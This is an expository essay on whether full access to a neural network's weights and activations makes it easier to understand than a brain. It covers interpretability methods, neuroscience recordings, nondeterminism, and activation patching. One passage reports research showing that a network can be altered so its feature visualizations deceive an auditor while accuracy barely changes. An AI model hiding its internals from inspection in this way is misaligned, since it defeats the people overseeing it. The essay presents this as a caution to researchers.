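# Does full observability make neural networks easier to understand than brains?

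## The claim and what it compares

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through many simple units. Developers choose the general layout, and a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network until the outputs are good enough. Because nobody writes the network's behaviour line by line, it may work very well while its developers have little idea why. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computations its parts carry out.

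Neuroscientists face much the same problem with brains and have worked on it for longer. Both groups use similar methods, such as recording from units and silencing some of them to see what changes. But interpretability researchers have full observability, which means they can see every weight and activation of a network (an example below explains both terms) and can copy, rerun and change the network at will. No neuroscientist has this for any brain, so people often describe interpretability as neuroscience with superpowers.

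The claim could mean only that experiments on artificial networks are easier to run, which hardly anyone disputes. A bolder reading is that artificial networks are therefore easier to understand. Eric Ho, chief executive of the interpretability company Goodfire, leans towards this reading in *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview. He points out that neuroscientists struggle to get any signal from a single neuron, while people who study artificial networks "get all of the data that you need", and he expects researchers to decode such networks fully by 2028. Ho has a commercial interest in this forecast because his company sells interpretability. Still, many people infer that they can understand a system because they have all the data, and that inference needs an argument.

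### A network with two units

A very small network shows what full observability means. It comes from *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, released as test cases for interpretability. The network reads two numbers in sequence and has to report the position of the second largest, that is, the smaller one.

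The network has two units, A and B, and ten weights. A weight is a learned number that sets how strongly one unit affects another, the input affects a unit, or a unit affects the output. At each step, a unit multiplies the values it receives by their weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The final value is the unit's activation.

ARC trained a network of this shape, worked out how it did the task, and then built a tidier version by hand in which every weight is +1 or −1. In the tidy version the new activations depend on the incoming number x and on the activations a and b from the step before, which both start at zero:

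- new a = max(0, x − a + b)
- new b = max(0, a − b − x)

After the last number, the network outputs a − b for the first position and b − a for the second. Its answer is the position with the larger output.

Suppose the inputs are 3 and then 5. After the 3, unit A is 3 and unit B is 0, because B's total of −3 becomes zero. After the 5, unit A is 5 − 3 = 2, and unit B stays at 0 because its total is again negative. The outputs are 2 and −2, so the network picks the first position, where the 3 was. A little algebra shows that the network always subtracts, leaving A with the amount by which the second number exceeds the first and B with the amount by which the first exceeds the second.

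Researchers can also ablate part of the network, by removing it or fixing its activation, to see what changes. This is the counterpart of a lesion in a brain. Holding unit B at zero throughout changes nothing when the inputs are 3 and then 5, but when they are 5 and then 3, both outputs are zero and the network has no answer. A test that used only the first order would miss that unit B matters.

Describing larger networks requires two more terms. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a pattern across many units, or a direction in the space of activations. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce a given behaviour. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives an example from image models in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A unit that detects cars combines signals from units that detect wheels, provided the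 wheels are underneath, with other visual signals.

### What a neuroscientist can record and change

We have nothing like the list of ten weights for a brain. A neuron often connects to thousands of others, both upstream and downstream, many of them far away, and the human brain has trillions of synapses, the sites where neurons pass signals to one another (Jain and Lichtman, 2026). Neuroscientists want a complete map of these connections, called a connectome.

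Neuroscientists can now record many more neurons at once than they used to. A podcast from The Transmitter (2024), a neuroscience news site, credits the neuroscientist Ken Harris as one of the first to use very dense electrodes, which record thousands of neurons simultaneously. That is still a tiny sample of a human or mouse brain. The recordings are also noisy, the electrodes cannot stay in forever, and the neurons change over the recording period.

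Neuroscientists can also intervene. They damage tissue, inject drugs that silence a region, stimulate cells with small currents, or use optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a flash can switch them on or off. Careful experiments with these tools can reveal a lot about how the brain is organised. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2016 experiment on mice that had to keep a planned movement in mind during a short delay. When the experimenters briefly silenced the relevant motor area in one half of the brain, its activity pattern soon recovered. When they silenced both halves, the pattern did not recover before the delay ended. The experimenters did not know any of the connection strengths, but the results suggest that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

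### Olah's six advantages

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Chris Olah, 2021) lists six advantages that interpretability researchers have over neuroscientists, and is the best-known list of its kind. Olah helped found the field of interpretability and later co-founded Anthropic. The note is short and informal, and in it Olah admits to knowing little about neuroscience.

Researchers can record how every unit in an artificial neural network responds to as many stimuli as they like, and for image networks they commonly use millions of pictures. The recordings have no noise, the units don't tire, and researchers can return to the same units later to measure something they missed. They also have the weights, which give the sign and strength of every connection. Even a perfect connectome would not show whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. Because researchers also know the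 formula each unit computes, they have in principle all they need to reason through the whole network. Olah calls this tricky in practice, but reports that people have read algorithms directly off the weights.

Another advantage of neural networks is that researchers can optimize a stimulus directly on the unit they are studying. A unit that responds to photographs of dogs might detect a whole dog's head, only an ear, or something in the background that tends to appear with dogs. In a method called feature visualization, researchers start from random noise and adjust the image step by step to raise the unit's activation. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it raised the activation. If only an eye appears, the unit probably responds mainly to eyes. The method needs extra constraints to produce legible images, and Olah notes that these make the images harder to interpret. Neuroscientists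 have tried something similar by optimizing images on an artificial model of a biological neuron, but part of the resulting image may come only from the model.

Researchers can also intervene on a neural network by ablating any unit, forcing it to a chosen value, or editing single connections. And they can all study the same network, whereas two laboratories that work on mice have different mice, and each animal eventually dies. For example, Olah and colleagues elsewhere all know the same unit of the image classifier InceptionV1 as a car detector, and each of them can build on what the others have found about neighbouring units.

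The remaining advantage, weight-tying, depends much more on the kind of network. In a convolutional network, a design for processing images, many units have to share one set of weights. A unit that responds to a vertical edge in the top left corner has copies that respond to the same edge everywhere else in the picture. If the copies cover a grid of 100 by 100 positions, researchers can understand all 10,000 units by studying one. Olah estimates that in many such networks, this reduces the number of neurons to study in early vision by 10,000-fold or more. With copies counted once, early vision in InceptionV1, very generously defined, has about 1,000 neurons, few enough for researchers to study one at a time. Human V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual signals, has about 150 million.

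The comparison is a little lopsided because it leaves out the copies of each neuron in InceptionV1 but includes the many cells in V1 that do similar jobs for different parts of the visual field. But weight sharing guarantees that the copies in InceptionV1 have the same connections, while a neuroscientist cannot assume this about similar cells in V1.

Weight sharing helps much less with understanding language models. They do reuse their weights at every position in a text, so nobody has to study a unit again for each word, but there is still too much to study. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and suspects that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts. Early vision seems to need only a short list of local patterns that recur all over an image, which convolution exploits. No one has found a comparably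 short list for language. Five of Olah's six advantages therefore carry over to the systems that people now most want to understand, but weight sharing no longer makes it feasible to look at everything.

### Full access, unhelpful neurons

Two and a half years after Olah's note, Anthropic published *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023), a summary of its paper *Towards Monosemanticity*. The summary accepts the whole case for access. It compares the position of Anthropic's researchers with that of neuroscientists and calls experiments on artificial networks "much, much easier to run" because researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test any possible input.

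They then report that individual neurons do not have consistent relationships to what the network does. One neuron in a small language model was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In an older image model, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and a common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

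The researchers already had complete data on the neuron, so more recording would not have helped. They made progress by changing what they counted as a part. They trained a second network to re-express the activity of 512 neurons as combinations of more than 4,000 features, and a blinded human evaluator rated the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Anthropic concluded that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was engineering rather than science. That was optimistic, and even the verdict on neurons now looks too sweeping. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description as the features from such second networks, meaning that about as few of them are needed at a time. Years later, researchers with complete access to their networks were still revising their view of which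 parts to look at.

### Missing data and missing concepts

A lack of data or a lack of concepts can keep someone from understanding a system. Understanding is data-limited when the missing measurements would let researchers explain the system with ideas they already have. It is concept-limited when researchers could have every measurement and still not know which quantities to follow or how the pieces fit together. Full observability removes only the first limit, so the superpowers claim is strong if neuroscience is mainly data-limited and weak if it is mainly concept-limited.

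Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* develops a helpful comparison between neural networks and compiled computer programs. A compiled file contains everything the program does, and anyone can read every digit of it. Understanding how the program works still requires reverse-engineering, because the names and structure that made sense to a programmer are gone. A neural network never had a programmer to supply them.

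ARC's networks provide a cleaner test because they are so small that neither lack of access nor size can explain much of the difficulty in understanding them. ARC considers the trained ten-weight network fully understood, and its researchers could derive from the weights alone that the network errs about once in 13,000 cases. They think they more or less understand a network with 32 weights. The next one they studied closely has 16 units and 432 weights, and finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They could say what five of the units do. One, for instance, roughly tracks the largest number seen before the most recent one. The analysis stalled on the other eleven, most of which have denser connections.

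All 432 of the network's weights would fit on a sheet of paper, so a lack of data is hardly the problem. But ARC sets a high bar for an explanation, which must yield an estimate of the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, about as efficiently as testing the network on random inputs. In the online discussion of *AlgZoo*, a reader offered a fairly detailed account of how the network encodes positions. The reply was that this seemed to be getting close, but that the regularities would have to follow from the weights, not just from observation. By a looser standard, one might say that people already partly understand the network.

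Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), who want a theory of how networks learn, make a similar diagnosis in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They stress that every weight, activation and training step can be measured, and attribute the main difficulty to complexity rather than opacity. They are optimistic that simple laws will emerge, but expect them to come from theory that makes sense of the measurements, which is what one would look for if the main obstacle were a lack of concepts.

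Our understanding of brains is surely limited to a large extent by missing data, since nobody knows the strengths of most connections. There are also signs that neuroscientists have trouble making sense of the data they do have. The host of The Transmitter's podcast remarks that the field is still working out what to do with its recordings of thousands of neurons. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (ccli, 2026) describes a neuroscientist's impression, after a four-hour tutorial at the field's largest computational conference, that even how to compare two sets of neural signals is an open question. At the same conference, Olah told the audience that language models are easier to study than brains, and that people who cannot figure out the former probably cannot figure out the latter. Olah had already listed the advantages of studying neural networks in the Lex Fridman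 Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), and added that "despite having all those advantages, it's really hard".

Access can help even where concepts are lacking. Hu and colleagues argue that researchers should treat their choice of part, such as a neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis and test it against the levels above and below. These tests are quicker and easier to run in an artificial network than in an animal. The method Anthropic used to find its features also depends on access, because it needs huge numbers of recorded activations. So the disagreement is partly about how much fast experiments speed up the search for good concepts, and there is little evidence on that so far.

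### What "understand" may mean

The answer also depends on what one is trying to achieve. Thompson argues in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that people debating neural networks as models of the brain cannot agree on what counts as progress until they specify the goal. "Understanding" can refer to at least three goals.

One aim is to predict what the system will do on new inputs. This is trivial for an artificial network once the input is chosen, because anyone can run a copy and look. It is harder to foresee the network's behaviour on inputs that nobody has thought to try, and having a copy is not enough for that. Good prediction also does not guarantee insight. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) gives the example of Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to forecast the positions of the planets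 while being wrong about how they move. The Transmitter's *Trading places* gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug that eases the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and can also cause headaches. An algorithm might use the headaches to predict that a patient's Parkinson's symptoms will ease, even though treating the headaches would not affect those symptoms.

A second goal is to change the system as intended. Full observability gives its largest advantage here, because researchers can make a change, measure its effect on as many inputs as they can run, and undo it. They may need only a modest understanding of the mechanism. Amodei recounts that when Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. Medicine has many similar cases, such as L-DOPA, in which people can change a brain's activity for some purpose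 without fully understanding what it computes.

The most demanding goal is to describe the algorithm, which means stating what each part contributes and why the whole gives the right answer. Changing a part and watching the result is not enough for this. Hu and colleagues separate the question of whether a part matters from the question of what it does, and the two-unit network shows why. Ablating unit B proves that the network needs B when the inputs are 5 and then 3, but that result fits equally well with B storing the first number or merely signalling "second position". B actually performs a subtraction and sets negative results to zero, which someone discovered by recognising the subtraction in the weights.

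## Recording: exact weights, noiseless activations and the choice of inputs

Neuroscientists record only some of a brain's neurons, and they rarely know how strongly one neuron affects another. The same stimulus produces different responses each time, and the tissue changes while they study it. Full observability removes these problems for an artificial network, apart from small rounding errors. But researchers still have to choose which inputs to run, and their conclusions about a unit can depend heavily on that choice.

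### Recording only some of the neurons

Even a very large project covers only a small part of a mammal's brain. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* presents one of the most ambitious, which combines the wiring of a millimetre-scale piece of cortex with recordings of its activity. In an earlier study of this kind, researchers traced a thousand synapses by hand and obtained the connections among 29 cells. The new map is far larger but still needs a lot of proofreading, and the available sensors and microscopes limit how many neurons researchers can record at once while still detecting single electrical pulses.

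The neurons that nobody records can also mislead researchers about the ones they do record. Suppose neuron A sends its signal to B and to C, and B and C have no connection with each other. A's activity varies around zero with a variance of 1, and

- B = A + noise
- C = A + noise

The two noise terms are independent of A and of each other, and each has a variance of 1, so B and C each have a variance of 2. They share only A, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 1 / √(2 × 2) = 0.5. Someone who records only B and C sees a substantial correlation and may well conclude that one drives the other.

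Recording A as well solves the problem in this simple case. Once we subtract A's contribution, only the independent noise is left, and the correlation falls to zero. But this works only if the recording of A is accurate. If the electrode adds error with a variance of 1, the best possible correction removes only half of the shared variance, and B and C still correlate at 1/3.

In an artificial network, nobody needs to infer the connection from the activity. The weights are all in a table:

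| | from A | from B | from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **to A** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **to B** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **to C** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The weights between B and C are zero, so neither unit directly affects the other, however strongly they correlate. In a larger network, B might still affect C through other units, but the table would include those connections too.

Das and Fiete showed in 2020 that neuroscientists may infer the wrong connections between neurons even if they can record every neuron. They simulated a ring of neurons, each with the same pattern of connections to the others, and varied the strength of all the connections together. According to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020), when the connections were strong, a wide range of methods inferred connections between neurons that were highly correlated but not connected. This happened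 even with unlimited data from every cell.

Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) attributes such false connections to a mismatch between the statistical model and the process that generates the activity. In the three-neuron example above, subtracting A's contribution works because we know that B's and C's activity is A's activity plus noise. If they responded to the square of A instead, subtracting a multiple of A would leave the squared part in both, and the leftover correlation would look like a connection. Neuroscientists never know the exact form of the response, so some mismatch is inevitable. The lab proposes suppressing the network briefly and sampling its activity shortly afterwards, while it is far from its usual state.

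Real recordings usually have both problems. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* shows that unobserved activity distorts estimates of how the recorded neurons affect one another, and that the distortion is worse when the coupling is strong. So even a perfect recording of every neuron's activity would give neuroscientists much less than interpretability researchers have, because it would not include the weights. For questions about which neurons affect which, knowing the weights is probably a bigger advantage than recording all the activity.

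### Unknown connection strengths in a worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers published a map of its wiring in 1986. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* points out that the original map left a major gap among the neurons of the ventral cord, which runs along the belly, but the map is now nearly complete. Every worm has the same neurons, with largely the same connections. If a wiring map is enough to predict how signals travel through any nervous system, it should be enough for *C. elegans*.

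Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They genetically modified worms so that light could activate each neuron and a fluorescent protein would brighten with the neuron's calcium level, an indirect sign of electrical activity. They then immobilised 113 worms and activated one neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm, while recording from the others.

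The experiment covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the worm's head. In 1,310 of them (6%), activating one neuron had a reliable effect on the other. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers set a strict statistical standard and many pairs passed neither the test for a connection nor the test for its absence. These effects could pass through other neurons.

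Randi and colleagues compared the results with a simulation built on the wiring map, using gene expression to estimate which connections excite and which inhibit. Neuron pairs with larger predicted responses tended to respond more strongly, but the predictions had an R² below zero, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the strengths and signs of the mapped connections to fit the measurements, the match improved but was still poor.

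Part of the reason is that neurons also communicate outside synapses. They release molecules called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to other cells. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, so the simulation predicted that three other types of neuron would not respond to it, but all three responded strongly. In mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides, the responses shrank or disappeared. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of this "wireless" signalling, which a map of synapses leaves out.

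*Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a later simulation in which the wiring looks much more useful. It allows connections only where the worm has synapses, but learns their strengths from recordings of stimulated worms. Its accuracy in predicting the responses of new animals was 92% of the maximum set by how reproducible those responses are. Shuffling the wiring made it much less accurate, and adding connections that are not on the map did not help. These results are evidence against a large role for wireless signals, although chains of synapses in the model might be reproducing some of their effects. Perhaps much of the poor fit in 2023 came from the assumptions of the earlier simulation. But both studies had to stimulate live worms to find out how strong the connections are, which the map doesn't show.

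The worm is therefore an example of how much can go wrong when important measurements are missing. In an artificial network, the signs and strengths of the connections are known and signals travel only along the listed connections, so the worm is not evidence that complete access to such a network will disappoint in the same way. Researchers could make a similar atlas for a network with 302 units by running an input once normally and then 302 more times, changing a different unit each time. They would get every effect exactly, in well under a second. The atlas would still not explain what the network computes, and we can't judge from the worm how hard that further step is, because neuroscientists are still working on the earlier one.

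### Noisy responses and changing tissue

When Randi and colleagues activated the same neuron repeatedly, a downstream neuron often responded on some trials and not on others. The size, timing and even the sign of the response varied. Neuroscientists usually average over trials to deal with this, but random noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials, so cutting it to a quarter takes 16 times as many. Some pairs of neurons in the atlas have 59 measurements, while others have just one.

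Averaging over trials can also hide a neuron's response. If a neuron is excited on half of the trials and equally inhibited on the other half, perhaps because the animal was in a different state, its average response is zero and it looks uninvolved.

An artificial network gives practically the same activations every time it processes the same input, so researchers need to record only one run. When they change one of two identical copies, they can attribute any difference between the copies to the change. A unit may still respond differently to two sentences that look alike to us, but that variation is part of how the network works, and researchers can find out which words cause it.

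A brain can also change while it is being recorded. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* notes that a worm can learn within a minute-long trial, and that each worm's neural dynamics are unique. An average over many trials and animals may therefore not describe any actual worm at any moment. The recording tools change the animal too. The worms in the signal atlas were from a modified strain that crawled at about a fifth of normal speed or less.

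An artificial network avoids all this, since its weights stay fixed after training unless someone changes them. A language model may behave differently as a conversation goes on, but its input contains the whole conversation, so researchers can replay it. However, developers keep releasing new versions with new weights, so someone who has explained a unit in one version has to check whether anything like it exists in the next.

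### Small differences between runs

Running the same input twice doesn't always give exactly the same numbers, because computers round, and rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding the first result to 10²⁰ drops the 0.1. If it first subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

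A language model calculates each activation by adding up many terms. Companies that run these models save time by processing requests from several users in a batch, and the software splits the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. Someone who sends the same question twice may therefore get slightly different activations if more people are using the service the second time.

These differences are tiny, but they can grow. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If two candidates for the next token are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token then follows from a different text. Thinking Machines asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at a setting that always picks the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs were identical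 for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The effect can be large enough to distort experiments. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The accuracy of one small reasoning model on a short mathematics test varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in bfloat16, a common number format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Its accuracy did not vary in float32, which keeps about seven. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) warns that many evaluations still rest on the false assumption that the same prompt will always produce the same text.

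Rounding is less of a problem for people who study activations. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how much it affects three open-weight models and the probes that read them. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property, such as whether a message is spam, from a model's activations. In bfloat16, changing the batch size altered the activations by roughly 1%. In float32, the activations at the end of the prompt were identical to the last digit in almost every case for two of the models.

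Only 0.076% of the probes' classifications changed between the two runs when both processed the same prompt, compared with 12.9% when the models had generated different texts. Nearly all of the instability therefore came from the differences in text. Researchers can avoid most of it by saving the text a model generates and feeding it back in as a fixed input when they study the activations again.

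They can also eliminate the variation by making the software add numbers in the same order every time. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but a test that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Neuroscientists cannot do this with a brain. So it is still fair to call activations noiseless, as long as researchers control how they run the network or at least record the settings.

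### Closed weights and large recordings

Full observability is of little use without access to the weights. The companies behind the leading language models keep the weights private, so only their own staff and perhaps a few invited outsiders can study these models from the inside. Everyone else can only send inputs and read the outputs, which is less access than a neuroscientist gets by inserting an electrode into a brain. Most outside researchers study smaller open-weight models, as Khatri did, and hope that the results carry over. They also can't check what a company reports about the inside of its own best model. The restriction is commercial and legal, and a company could lift it at any time.

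Those who do have the weights cannot keep every recording. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open-weight model, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, meaning that each layer passes on 4,096 numbers for every token. At 2 bytes per number, that makes

32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes,

or about 0.26 MB per token. A billion tokens would need 262 TB. The text itself would fit into about 4 GB and the model into 16 GB. The estimate even leaves out the units inside each layer, of which there are many more, and a billion tokens is a tiny amount compared with the trillions in the training data.

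Researchers can work around this limit by keeping the text and the weights and recomputing any activation when they need it. They can also store a sample of the activations, or save only the layers that interest them.

### More inputs than anyone can run

Researchers can record every unit in a network, but only on a tiny fraction of its possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible ten-token inputs. A computer that had processed a billion of them per second since the Big Bang would have covered about one in 200 billion billion. Most of these inputs are gibberish, but even if only one in 10²⁷ made sense, 10²⁰ would be left. Real prompts can be thousands of tokens long, which makes the number of possible inputs far larger.

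The weights determine the network's response to all these inputs, including those nobody has tried. But to work out the responses without running the network on each input, researchers need a general argument about what the network does. A little algebra provides one for a network with two units. ARC could not find one for most of its 16-unit network, and nobody is close to finding one for a large language model. In practice, researchers run a network on some collection of texts or images, look for patterns in the activations, and hope that the patterns hold for other inputs.

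*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how badly this can go wrong. The researchers studied BERT, an older language model from Google, using a common method for working out what a neuron does. They ran a large number of sentences through the network, picked the ten that activated the neuron most, and looked for what those ten had in common.

The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the network's final layer depended on the dataset. Among about 164,000 questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs by artists such as Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they were about historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. From the Quora questions alone, it would have been natural to call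 neuron 221 a neuron for song titles.

Neuron 221 was typical. The researchers had two annotators look for patterns in the top ten sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons, mixed with random sets of sentences, without telling them which were which. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the study's four datasets, which a study using only one dataset would have missed.

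More surprisingly, the method worked just as well on random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons. Both annotators found patterns for 82% of them. A clear pattern in the top examples is weak evidence that a neuron has a special role, because most random mixtures of neurons produce one too.

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer an explanation. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so sentences about songs end up close together, as do sentences about battles. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours, which tend to have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences differ between datasets. People are also good at seeing patterns, and sometimes see ones that aren't there. One annotator reported 40 patterns for 25 directions, while another reported 23 for 40.

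The researchers also checked, for each neuron, whether particular words became steadily more or less common as its activation rose. Between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend within a single dataset, but only 1.9% showed one in all four. Even 1.9% is far more than one would expect by chance, so BERT does have some directions with a stable meaning, though the top ten sentences are a poor way to find them.

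Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets to guard against this illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) follows this advice by using a large mixture of text. It also concentrates on neurons that promote one particular next token, which are more likely to do the same thing in every kind of text. It acknowledges that the illusion could still return if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text. A broader dataset makes this mistake less likely, but no dataset covers more than a tiny part of the 10⁴⁷ possible inputs.

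### Inputs made to order

Researchers can also skip the dataset and construct an input themselves with feature visualization, the step-by-step method from Olah's list. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes each step as

x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x

Here x is the image, f(x) is the unit's activation, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The last term is the gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel on the activation. If an image has two pixels, p and q, and the unit computes 2p − q, the gradient is 2 for p and −1 for q. With η = 0.1, a step raises p by 0.2 and lowers q by 0.1, which increases the activation by 0.5.

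In a real network, the gradient changes with every step. The process usually ends at a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve, though a completely different image might activate the unit even more. Computing the gradient also requires the formula and the weights, so neuroscientists have to use a model of the neuron instead.

Even if everything in the final image raised the unit's activation, as Olah argues, the same things need not activate it in ordinary photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do. They looked at units in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah and colleagues had studied in detail. Each of these units stands for one category, such as cats or airplanes, so there is no doubt about what it should detect.

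If a visualization of the cat unit captures how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do throughout the network. Geirhos and colleagues measured this layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the visualizations scored close to 0, which means that a visualization of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

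The test covers only one network and one way of making visualizations, and units in earlier layers may do better. But the visualizations raised the right unit's activation by a route that the network does not normally use, even though nobody had tampered with the network.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone can tamper with a network to make its visualizations misleading. They added a few units that detect whether an image is a photograph or a visualization in progress, which is easy because visualizations look artificial. The altered unit still responded to feathers in photographs, but a different unit determined its output during visualization, which produced a picture of a donut. They could also make the visualizations show the Mona Lisa. When they altered the whole last layer so that its units showed each other's visualizations, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1%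 to 68.7%. An auditor who relied on such pictures to inspect a company's network could be misled, even with access to every weight.

There is also a mathematical reason to be careful with feature visualization, which searches for the input with the highest activation. Researchers sometimes look for the lowest as well. Two functions can share these points and still differ widely between them. For inputs from 0 to 1, both x and x²⁰ are lowest at 0 and highest at 1, but at 0.9, x is 0.9 and x²⁰ is about 0.12. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing both extremes does not guarantee that we can tell even whether the response to a new input will be closer to the highest or the lowest value.

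The proof covers the worst case and assumes that we have only the visualizations. Interpretability researchers also have the weights and can run as many ordinary examples as they like, so their position is better. But the proof does rule out replacing this other evidence with a sufficiently good visualization. Hu and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers should ask how much of a result depends on the method of measurement before they interpret it.

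Newer methods produce better pictures. In a study with 58 participants, *VITAL* (2025) found that people understood its visualizations considerably better than those of an earlier method. But an image can be easy to recognise and still take an unusual route through the network, so Geirhos and colleagues ask developers of new methods to run the layer-by-layer comparison as well. They recommend using visualizations to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always together with examples from a dataset. Using both helps because a dataset may not contain the inputs that matter most to a unit, while an optimised image may show something that the unit would never encounter in a photograph.

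## Intervening: exact copies and precise changes

A recording shows when a unit is active, but not whether that activity affects the output. To find out, researchers have to change the unit. In an artificial network, they can change a single number and compare the result with that of an untouched copy. This shows exactly what the change did to the output, but working out what the unit normally does is much harder.

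### What an exact copy saves

Suppose a neuroscientist wants to know whether silencing a few cells affects a neuron's response. The response varies between trials with a standard deviation of s, and silencing the cells changes its average by s/2. The neuroscientist runs some trials with silencing and some without, and compares the averages. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

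2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s ÷ (s/2))² = 2 × 7.84 × 4 ≈ 63 trials.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the desired chance of detection. Even after all 126 trials, the margin of error is about 0.35s, which is large for an effect of 0.5s.

An interpretability researcher can measure how a change to a network affects its output on a given input with only two runs, one of the original network and one of an altered copy. If the software handles rounding the same way in both runs, any difference between the outputs is due to the change.

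However, the effect may differ on other inputs. Ablating a unit might lower the right answer's score by 2 on one sentence, leave it unchanged on another and raise it by 1 on a third. Researchers still have to sample inputs to estimate the average effect. If the effects have a standard deviation of d, a sample of 100 inputs leaves a margin of error of about 0.2d. Rare effects are easy to miss. If a unit matters on 2% of inputs, there is a 36% chance that a random sample of 50 contains none of them.

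### One patch, step by step

Most language models are transformers, which represent each token by a long list of numbers. Each layer adds its output to these lists, so each list is a running total. A layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a block of units that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's running total into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A higher score makes the token more probable.

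Suppose we want to know which attention heads help a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". To ablate a head, we run the model once normally and once with the head's output replaced by, say, zeros, while the later layers compute as usual. If the score of "Paris" falls, the model was using the head, though perhaps only to promote city names in general or to help with grammar.

Activation patching can rule out some of these possibilities by copying an activation from one run into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it in three steps:

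1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the scores. The model should now prefer "Rome".
3. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" again, but replace one head's output with the saved output from the first run.

A head that only promotes city names produces similar output in both sentences, so patching it makes little difference. If patching a head makes the model answer "Paris", that head's output probably carries information about the landmark or its location.

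To measure the effect, we can subtract the score of "Rome" from the score of "Paris". Suppose the difference is 4 in the first run, −4 in the second and 0 in the third. The patch has then undone half of the drop from 4 to −4, since (0 − (−4)) ÷ (4 − (−4)) = 0.5.

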